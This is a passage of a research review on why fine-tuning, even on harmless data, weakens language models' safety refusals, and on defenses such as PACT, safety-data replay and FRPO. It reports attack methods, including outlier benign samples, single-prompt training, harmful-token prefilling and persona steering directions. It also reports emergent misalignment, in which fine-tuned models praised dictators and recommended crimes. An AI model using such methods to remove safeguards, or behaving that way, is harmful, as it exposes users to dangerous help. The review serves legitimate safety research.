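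In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 100 harmless outliers, meaning examples with an unusually large effect on the model's weights. The model's average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.18 to about 3.5 with examples from Alpaca and 3.7 with examples from Dolly. Fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples gave a score of 3.55, while random harmless examples left it near 1.2.

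Many of the outliers that Guan and colleagues first found had very short answers. In a separate test on one category of harm, training on randomly chosen examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also weakened refusals considerably. Their explanation is that safety training concentrates on the first tokens of an answer, which are the only tokens these short answers have. Models trained on the short answers gave short, less useful replies, so the researchers revised their method to favor longer answers, which produced more detailed harmful replies.

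This is compatible with the finding that long, open-ended answers are risky. Short answers put the entire training signal on the opening of the response, and long answers to open-ended questions may teach the model to begin helpfully across many kinds of requests. Answer length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a dataset is safe.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a more direct explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. They argue that a harmless example is dangerous when the aligned model would at first refuse it, because training on the answer teaches the same switch from refusal to compliance as a harmful example does. To test this, they altered harmless prompts so that Llama-3.1-8B often refused them, and trained it on the original harmless answers.

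How much the training weakened refusals depended on whether the model could isolate what had provoked them. When the cause was easy to isolate, the model initially refused 94 percent of the training prompts, and after training it failed to refuse just 5 percent of harmful requests. It had probably learned to ignore one feature of the prompts without becoming more compliant in general. When the cause was hard to isolate, the model initially refused 91 percent of the training prompts and afterwards failed to refuse 69 percent of harmful requests. That rate was 11 percent when the cause was hard to isolate but provoked refusals only 33 percent of the time.

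The size of the loss is consistent with this account. If a model refuses a prompt 91 percent of the time, all compliant openings together have a probability of at most 9 percent, so the loss on any one of them is at least 2.4 nats. Training on a harmless answer therefore produces large gradients on the first few tokens, much as training on a harmful one does. However, each version was trained only once, and any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a failure to refuse.

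In the same study, ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage, which is hard to reconcile with the large increases that Cao and colleagues found. The training data may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues built their training sets from a cleaned version of Alpaca and left out examples with safety-related words, and they point out that some datasets in earlier work contain examples that content filters flag. Training settings also differed, and the results above show that the outcome can depend heavily on the amount of data and the random seed.

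### Where harmless training changes the model

A model that stops refusing might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and comply anyway. To test which, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to separate the two kinds of request in each aligned model. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

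At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of requests about as well in every fine-tuned model as in the aligned one. But at the last token before the reply, where the model computes the reply's first token, the separation fell to a median of 38 percent of its original value in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in models that still refused. Across the 138 models, those that lost more separation tended to comply more, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

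Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore seems to preserve the information about harmfulness but change what the model does with it as the reply begins. This is consistent with the KL being concentrated on the first tokens, although a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different analysis of Llama-3-8B.

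Single-prompt training may have a wider effect. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, and its average rating fell from 7.97 before the training to 5.96 after it. This result doesn't contradict the findings on harmless data, because a model's stated ratings are not the same as its internal activations, and this training rewarded harmful replies directly.

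*SafeCOMM* (2025) measured the per-token KL divergence of models fine-tuned on telecommunications data from the unaligned base model. On unsafe requests, the divergence was high at the first few tokens and then fell quickly. The paper presents this as evidence that the fine-tuning damaged safety, but an aligned model that had lost nothing would show the same pattern, because safety training itself separates a model from its base mainly at those tokens. The pattern is better evidence for shallow remaining safety training than for damage from the telecommunications data.

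### Attempts to train safety more deeply

If refusals are fragile because they depend on a few opening tokens, safety training that also affects later tokens should make refusals harder to remove. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which the reply starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. As intended, this raised the KL divergence from the pretrained model at later tokens. When they again started the reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 2.8 percent of the time, down from 42.1 percent before this training.

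The deeper training also reduced the damage from harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the refusals. Shallow safety training therefore explains why so few steps are enough, but not why the attack works at all. Harmful examples train the model on every token of the reply, so they can also undo changes at later positions.

More recent work still describes current safety training as shallow. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. They measured each model's KL divergence from the same model before this training, with the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded, rather than being concentrated at the first few tokens.

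The safety of the reply still depended on a short stretch of text containing the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly. A refusal no longer has to occur in the opening words, but a fine-tuning attack might still succeed by changing the decision. Their benchmarks test resistance to harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation, not resistance to further training.

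Reasoning before a reply doesn't by itself protect a model. Russinovich and colleagues used single-prompt training to attack 15 models, including several trained to reason at length before answering. The attack's average score across all 15 was 79 percent. This score is the rate at which harmful requests succeed multiplied by the share of ordinary ability the model keeps.

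## Why the change reaches prompts that were never trained on

In the attacks described above, training on ten harmful examples, or even on one mild request, also stopped models from refusing many other harmful requests. A developer who measures divergence only on the training prompts can miss these changes entirely, just as an average over many prompts can hide a large change on a few.

Researchers have offered three explanations. One is that the model acts as a blend of writers, and training on harmful examples increases the share of a harmful writer. Another is that all prompts share the same weights, so training on some prompts can change the responses to others. A third is that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their earlier behavior. The explanations overlap, and more than one may be right.

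### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned aligned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Some of these models praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. They gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

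If the rate on these questions had been one in a million before training, raising it to 20 percent would require at least 2.3 nats of divergence from the aligned model, and raising it to 6 percent would require at least 0.60 nats.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The apparent intentions of whoever wrote the examples seem to matter too.

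The reported rates are hard to compare across studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cutoff scores, and that the usual test can count lost ability as misalignment. Across eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

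### A blend of writers

A pretrained model has learned from many kinds of authors. The mixture account simplifies them to two, a harmful writer $P_-$ and an ordinary writer $P_+$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \alpha\,P_-(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,P_+(y \mid x)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the probability that the harmful writer is the one replying. By Bayes' rule, each training example multiplies the odds of the harmful writer by how much likelier the example is under that writer than under the ordinary one. Suppose $\alpha$ starts at one in a million and each of ten examples is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times likelier under the harmful writer. The odds become

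$$10^{-6} \times (e^2)^{10} = 10^{-6} \times e^{20} \approx 485$$

or 485 to 1 in favor of the harmful writer. Seven examples would already make the two about equally likely. If the harmful writer started out a thousand times rarer, 11 examples would be enough.

The training examples provide evidence about who is writing, so they affect the model's response to every prompt. If the harmful writer complies with half of all requests for weapon instructions and the ordinary writer complies with none, training raises the compliance rate from one in 2 million to almost 50 percent, even if none of the examples involved such requests.

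In this example, the divergence on the training prompts is about 2 nats, which is the average log ratio between the two writers on those prompts. On other prompts, it can range from zero, where the two writers give the same answers, to 13.8 nats, the maximum when the harmful writer's original weight is one in a million.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who inserts vulnerabilities into code unasked is more likely to be malicious, while someone who does so on request may only be following instructions. This fits the finding that models don't become broadly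 misaligned when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. It also fits the finding that a model trained to use archaic bird names said the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their explanation is.

### Behavior expectation bounds

The strongest mathematical support for the mixture account comes from work on prompts. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give every sentence a behavior score from −1 to 1 and ask how long a prompt must be to lower a model's average score to the harmful writer's level. They call the results behavior expectation bounds.

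They assume that the harmful writer's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt. They also assume that each further sentence by this writer favors it over the ordinary writer by more than $\beta$ nats on average. Some prompt with a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences then brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. One can construct such a prompt by sampling text from the harmful writer. The length depends on $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the same quantity as the divergence needed to make a rare behavior certain, so making the harmful writer a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9/\beta$ sentences.

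For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30, which puts the harmful writer's weight between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They estimate that $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, these values imply a prompt length of about one to seven sentences. In a test on Llama 2 13B chat, the fitted values predicted a change after about three sentences, close to what they observed. Adding a prompt that told the model to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

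Nobody can extract the two writers from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the harmful writer. This stand-in was about five times easier to distinguish from the aligned model than from the pretrained one. They conjecture from this that safety training may make the harmful writer rarer but also easier to elicit.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

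These bounds assume fixed weights. When a model reads a prompt, its probabilities for the next sentence are conditional probabilities, so Bayes' rule applies exactly to any mixture that describes the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by gradient descent, which follows a different rule.

To see how different, let training adjust only the log odds $z$ of the harmful writer. The slope of the log probability of an example $y$ is

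$$\frac{d \ln P(y)}{dz} = \alpha_y - \alpha$$

where $\alpha_y$ is the harmful writer's weight after a Bayesian update on $y$. For an example that is $e^2$ times likelier under a one-in-a-million writer, the slope is only 0.000006. Bayes' rule would raise the log odds by 2. For a single blatant example that is $e^{20}$ times likelier under the harmful writer, the slope is 0.998. Bayes' rule treats ten of the mild examples exactly like one of the blatant kind, but gradient descent at first almost ignores the mild ones.

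Real training also repeats examples, and its effect depends on the learning rate. Training can change the writers themselves as well as their weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares how models play a range of characters before and after fine-tuning on harmful data, and suggests that the characters become cruder and less distinct. The figure of 485 to 1 therefore illustrates how little evidence could be enough, but it isn't an estimate of how many training examples a real model needs.

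### Evidence for and against the harmful writer

Nadaf looked for something like a harmful writer inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same replies twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the model's internal activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, including code, these differences lay in much the same few directions, with an overlap of 0.51 compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

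Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations. The rate of broadly misaligned answers was zero, compared with 27.7 percent in ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that broad misalignment depends on structure that existed before the harmful training, but it comes from a single aligned model, so the structure may date from pretraining or later training. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the contrast that makes the mixture account appealing. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

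Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthens internal features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Amplifying single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. But fine-tuning on related human-written documents didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. If training data caused broad misalignment simply by providing evidence about its author, the documents should have caused it too. One possible explanation is that answers in a chat are evidence about the Assistant, while documents are evidence about the people who wrote them.

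*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) presents a more serious challenge. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had a judge score how harmful the models' answers to 822 prompts were. They also measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the training data. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

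Telling the original models to act evil did not produce such a consistent pattern. Across four models on unfiltered prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. With the evil system prompt, it averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

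A single harmful writer who takes over every conversation doesn't fit these results well. A mixture of many writers, each harmful in some settings and ordinary in others, could fit them, but it could also fit almost any other pattern. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human scores (0.60).

### Shared weights

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt usually changes its replies to others. In a toy model, the log odds of a harmful reply to a prompt are the sum of a number shared by all prompts and a number specific to that prompt. Training starts from a base rate of one in a million and raises the log odds by 13.8 on ten prompts, which makes harmful and harmless replies equally likely on those prompts.

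Gradient descent on squared error finds the solution with the smallest total change in the weights. Raising the shared number increases the log odds on all ten training prompts at once, so it provides ten elevenths of the increase, and the private numbers provide the rest. On every untrained prompt, the log odds rise by 12.6 and the harmful rate reaches 22 percent. With only one training prompt, the shared number would provide half of the increase, and the harmful rate on untrained prompts would reach 0.1 percent.

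Shared weights can also produce an effect that Nadaf takes as a sign that the training works as evidence about the author. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than combining separately trained models did. When the toy model has one private number per subject, the shared number provides half of the increase after training on one subject and four fifths after training on four.

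Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a general result of this kind. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on prompts outside the training set:

$$\text{spillover} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Each training example has a gradient, the direction in weight space that changes the model's output on it fastest. When training is brief and the weights move little, the total change is close to a combination of these gradients. Awasthi and colleagues measure how strongly such combinations affect the other prompts, and call the smallest effect per unit of movement the tangent-space overlap, $\gamma_{\text{ov}}$. They show that

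$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma_{\text{ov}}\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $r_0$ is the initial error on the training examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest effect that a unit change in the weights has on the training outputs, and $c$ is a constant. Fitting the examples requires a certain amount of movement, and if every direction available for it also affects other prompts, those prompts must change.

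The bound applies to squared error, a small training set and a small change in the weights. It weakens as examples are added, because it depends only on the direction with the least spillover. In the toy model with two or more training prompts, some combinations of gradients change only private numbers, so the bound is zero even though the actual spillover is large. The bound also measures change of any kind, harmful or not.

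Awasthi and colleagues tested their explanation on linear models and on small networks, including one with a single attention layer. They changed the labels of a few dozen examples from one population and measured the effect on another. Spillover increased with the overlap, and penalizing movement of the weights reduced that movement but did not eliminate the spillover. The toy model helps explain this result. Such a penalty shrinks the shared and private numbers in the same proportion, so untrained prompts still receive ten elevenths of the change that training prompts receive. Awasthi and colleagues have not tested the explanation on language models.

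Awasthi and colleagues found that spillover could be larger on inputs farther from the training data. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the two studies measured distance differently. When a gradient step on one prompt changes a layer of a network, the effect on another prompt is proportional to the dot product of the two prompts' activations at that layer. The dot product is larger when the activations point in more similar directions, which is what Li and colleagues measured. It is also larger when the activations have greater magnitude, as they did for the more distant inputs in Awasthi and colleagues' experiments. Both results are therefore consistent with coupling through shared weights.

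Nadaf's measurements of the first training step also suggest that much of this coupling has little to do with harmful intent. A first step on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect they shared. After adjusting for gradient size, a first step on ordinary harmless chat had a stronger effect than either.

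### A fourth-power law

Some training tasks seem unrelated to safety at first and damage it later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation. They define the safety loss as the fall in the average log probability that the model gives to ideal replies on safety prompts. If the aligned model's replies already have exactly the ideal distribution, this loss equals

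$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{aligned} \,\|\, \text{fine-tuned})\big]$$

which is the forward KL from the aligned model, measured on the safety prompts. For a small change in the weights, it is approximately quadratic in that change, like the KL in the VibeThinker experiment. Springer and colleagues assume that only a few directions in weight space affect this quantity much.

If the training gradient has a component along these sensitive directions, the weights move along them in proportion to the training time $t$, and the safety loss grows as $t^2$. Springer and colleagues are more interested in the case where the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to them. The gradient changes as the weights move, and if it turns toward the sensitive directions, the movement along them grows as $t^2$. The loss is quadratic in the movement, so it grows at least as fast as

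$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\gamma^2 t^4$$

once the small initial component is negligible. Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions, weighted by their effect on safety.

If the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. A loss of 0.0001 nats after 100 steps would become 0.0016 nats after 200 steps and 1 nat after 1,000. As limits on forward KL, these values would let a one-in-a-million behavior reach probabilities of 0.01%, 0.16% and 63%. A developer who checked only after 100 steps would have little reason to worry. The 63% figure may be unrealistic because the fourth-power law describes only early training, and 1,000 steps may be well beyond that.

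The proof also assumes smooth training with infinitely small steps, while real training uses finite steps and random batches. More importantly, it assumes, without proving, that training turns toward the sensitive directions. The damage that Springer and colleagues describe as inevitable is inevitable only for tasks that meet this condition, and they found that calculating the relevant quantity for real models requires too much computation.

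Their experiments test other parts of the theory. In two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, a few directions did account for most of the sensitivity. They also fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and had a judge rate the harmfulness of the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training data | All weights trained | Small adapters trained |
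|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random math problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected as risky | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In experiments that trained all the weights, the amount of movement along sensitive directions separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, though not the selected Alpaca examples. This measure did not work reliably for adapters. None of the experiments tracked safety loss over time closely enough to test the fourth-power prediction.

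### Rebound

A third explanation is that fine-tuned models tend to return to their earlier behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2025) named this the rebound effect and described it as a pull toward the pretrained distribution when training continues on different data. If safety training is a small correction to much more extensive pretraining, almost any further training might weaken it, even on prompts absent from the new data.

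Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for such a pull. Let $S$ be the probability of an aligned reply. Let $a_i$ be the probability that an aligned reply opens with token $i$, $b_i$ the same probability for other replies, and $p_i$ the share of training examples that open with that token. In the simplest case, training on one prompt affects another exactly as it affects itself, and aligned replies never share an opening token with the others. The log odds of an aligned reply then change at a rate proportional to

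$$\underbrace{-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}$$

The rebound occurs because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text and so lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise write. If 99 percent of replies are refusals that all open with the same token, the rebound is −0.99, compared with about −0.10 per token if the refusals are spread evenly over ten opening tokens. Varied refusals should therefore survive unrelated training better than a single stock phrase.

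This formula doesn't include the pretrained distribution. The rebound pushes against whichever outcome is currently more common, adjusted for how varied the replies are, so it need not return the model to its pretrained rate. When the training data match what the model already writes, the two forces cancel exactly and the model doesn't drift.

Huang, Chen and Dong fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its original level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Likewise, models trained on misaligned answers soon lost most of their misalignment when trained on good ones. In another test, models trained on less varied safe answers lost their safety faster, as the formula predicts, even when the second stage used ordinary Alpaca instructions.

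The Alpaca test is the most relevant to untrained prompts, but the researchers had used Alpaca before the experiment to teach the pretrained models to follow instructions. The second stage may therefore have restored an earlier state simply by repeating the data that had produced it. Their results make this more plausible, because models relearned a behavior faster when they had trained on it for longer, even after later training had returned their measured behavior to its starting point.

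The speed of recovery may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in the length of the training answers. With lengths matched, the models could still go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Huang, Chen and Dong present their experiments as consistent with the theory but didn't measure the forces directly, so the evidence for a general pull toward the pretrained model remains weak.

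### Why training prefers the general change

Training a model to write insecure code seems to favor a broad change in its behavior, although the model could in principle learn to write such code and stay the same everywhere else. Li and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset, and none produced a model that fitted the training data at least as well and was better aligned on other subjects.

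The change may reach untrained prompts because the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights. In the toy model, training could raise the log odds on ten prompts and leave all others unchanged only by using private numbers, and the weights would then have to move 3.3 times as far as in the general solution. Both solutions fit the training examples equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor the larger change.

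A KL penalty on other prompts can at least partly confine the change to the trained prompts. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways to teach a model a new task without broader damage, using a limited amount of data that showed aligned behavior. Mixing this data into the training set was not enough to prevent misalignment. A simple penalty on KL divergence, measured on the alignment data, worked better than more sophisticated methods. But every method gave up some of the new ability to preserve alignment.

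A penalty that covers too few prompts can be misleading even when it succeeds on those prompts. Suppose the toy model must keep its replies to ten other prompts unchanged while it learns the ten training prompts. It can raise the shared number and lower the private numbers of the ten protected prompts to compensate. The divergence on the protected prompts is then zero, but the log odds on every remaining prompt still rise by 48 percent of the increase on the training prompts. With 100 protected prompts, the figure falls to 9 percent.

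Nadaf's experiment suggests that some narrow changes may be hard to separate from broad misalignment. Removing the shared directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in the training data.

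## Ways to limit the amplification, and how well they work

An ordinary KL penalty on the training data does little to preserve refusals. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned the aligned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news stories by topic, using training data in which 10 percent of the examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. The share of harmful test requests that the model complied with rose from 7 to 95 percent without a penalty, and to 73 percent with a penalty on KL from the aligned model.

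A developer can reduce the amplification further by applying the limit to particular tokens or prompts, limiting a different divergence, measuring from a different reference model, or making the behavior rarer before fine-tuning starts. Which of these methods work depends on who runs the training. A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data can impose any training objective, even if the data are malicious. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without the limits, so only protection built into the weights can help.

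### Protecting the first tokens

Qi and colleagues, who traced the loss of refusals to the first few tokens of a reply, designed a fine-tuning objective that protects those tokens. It works like supervised fine-tuning, except that it multiplies the gradient at each training token by a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+a_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad a_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

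The ratio $a_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model, before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the ratio grows, at a rate that depends on the constant $\beta_t$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When the ratio reaches 10, the weight is 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 for the rest.

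This weighting slows the amplification of an opening token but does not cap it. If training raises a token's log probability at a rate equal to the weight, raising its probability from one in a million to 50 percent would take 54 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning in the first position, and nearly 5 billion times as long in the next four. But the weight is never negative, so training never lowers such a token's probability, and updates at other positions can still raise it through the shared model parameters.

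The objective worked well in the original tests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 4.6 percent of requests with the objective and 88.9 percent without it. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the objective reduced that share from 23.4 percent to 3.2, while the summaries' score fell from 51.7 to 50.1. The largest drop in task performance was in math, where Llama's accuracy fell from 41.7 percent to 37.4.

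Wang and colleagues found that the same objective protected newer models much less. They trained on math problems, again with 10 percent harmful examples, and compared the objective with their own method, PACT.

| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | First-token limit | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful replies | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math accuracy | 56.6% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
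| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful replies | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math accuracy | 73.4% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful replies | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, math accuracy | 73.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

With the first-token limit, Qwen lost most of its refusals and learned no math. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their harmful-reply rates aren't directly comparable. The length of training may also matter, because an objective that only slows a change protects less as training goes on. Wang and colleagues made 7,500 updates (three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of two).

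### Protecting 50 safety tokens

PACT penalizes changes to particular tokens wherever they appear in a reply. To find them, Wang and colleagues had the aligned Qwen model answer harmful requests and compared its token probabilities with those of the pretrained model. They kept the 50 tokens with the largest average increase, including "I," "cannot" and "provide." Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens in the pretrained model, without any training, cut harmful replies from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. Doing the same to random tokens made almost no difference.

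During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes forward KL from the aligned model over only those 50 tokens. The aligned model is a poor reference on harmful training examples, because it becomes less likely to refuse once the beginning of a harmful answer is in its context. PACT therefore blends in the aligned model's predictions given the answer so far but not the user's request.

Most of the benefit comes from this correction to the reference. On the news task, narrowing the penalty from the full vocabulary to the 50 tokens lowered the harmful share only from 73 to 69 percent. Giving more weight to the tokens that differed most between the two models lowered it to 51.5 percent, and correcting the reference lowered it to 10.5 percent. Accuracy on the task stayed close to 89 percent.

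Even with PACT, the Qwen model trained on math complied with harmful requests four times as often as before. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent, because the scores move in steps of half a percent, which implies a test of only about 200 requests.

### Replaying safety data

Another approach is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, so that training also keeps the model's responses to harmful requests from changing much. Companies rarely publish their original safety data, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has each model write its own. The model writes risky requests and answers them, a second model flags the unsafe answers, and safe answers replace those. These examples make up 10 percent of the fine-tuning data.

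Training a model on replies sampled from its aligned version amounts to penalizing forward KL from that version. Forward KL only loosely limits new behaviors, but here the penalty applies to the prompts where refusals matter.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each of five harmless datasets, covering math, common sense and medicine. The table gives the average share of harmful replies afterwards.

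| Model | No safety data | Self-written safety data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.3% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5% | 13.7% |

Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point. The main exception was Mistral-7B, whose accuracy fell from 82.4 to 73.1 percent on a test of pronoun references and from 56.9 to 52.7 percent on medical questions.

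For Llama-3-8B, nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers came from the corrected answers. Replaying the model's own answers without corrections left the share of harmful answers at 5.9 percent. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0 percent, and replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.58 percent. The method therefore worked mainly by adding new safety training, and much less by keeping the model close to where it started.

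Adding safety data can also increase harmful replies. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama-3-8B's share of harmful replies to 31.6 percent, five times the rate with no safety data. Raising the self-written data's share of the training set from 10 to 30 percent increased Llama's harmful replies on one test from 0.9 to 8.1 percent.

The main experiments didn't include harmful training data. Replay may not be enough when the training data is harmful, since Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing in aligned examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

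### Preparing the aligned model for later training

The first-token limit, PACT and replay all require whoever runs the fine-tuning to cooperate. FRPO, introduced in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026), instead changes the safety training that comes before fine-tuning. It optimizes the aligned model to keep a high safety reward even after the most damaging change possible within a given KL budget.

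That worst case has a simple form. It is the tilted distribution from reinforcement learning with the sign reversed, so it multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and favors the replies with the lowest reward. FRPO therefore replaces the average reward in the training objective with

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ makes bad replies count for more. Suppose harmless replies earn 1 and harmful ones 0. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value that Sabbaghi and colleagues chose for safety training, a 1 percent rate of harmful replies costs the model 0.18, compared with 0.01 under the average reward. A one-in-a-million rate costs only 0.00003. Training would also almost never see such a reply, since it samples just eight per prompt.

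The researchers fine-tuned safety-trained Mistral and Qwen models on everyday instructions and on math problems. The models trained with FRPO kept more of their refusals than those trained with GRPO, the standard method, and learned the new task about as well. For Mistral, math accuracy was 56.2 percent with FRPO and 55.5 percent with GRPO. In a separate experiment with no safety component, models trained on math then learned to write code. With FRPO, accuracy on a math test fell from 73.0 to 64.5 percent, while with GRPO it fell to 42.3 percent.

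The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It ensures only that the average reward falls below the value of the objective by at most $\lambda$ per nat of divergence. At $\lambda = 0.2$, with rewards between 0 and 1, it gives no useful bound beyond 5 nats. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that most of 48 fine-tuning settings moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, which adds up to 4 to 60 nats over a 200-token reply. They used these per-token values to choose $\lambda$, although the derivation measures divergence over whole replies. The guarantee therefore covers much smaller changes than ordinary fine-tuning often makes.

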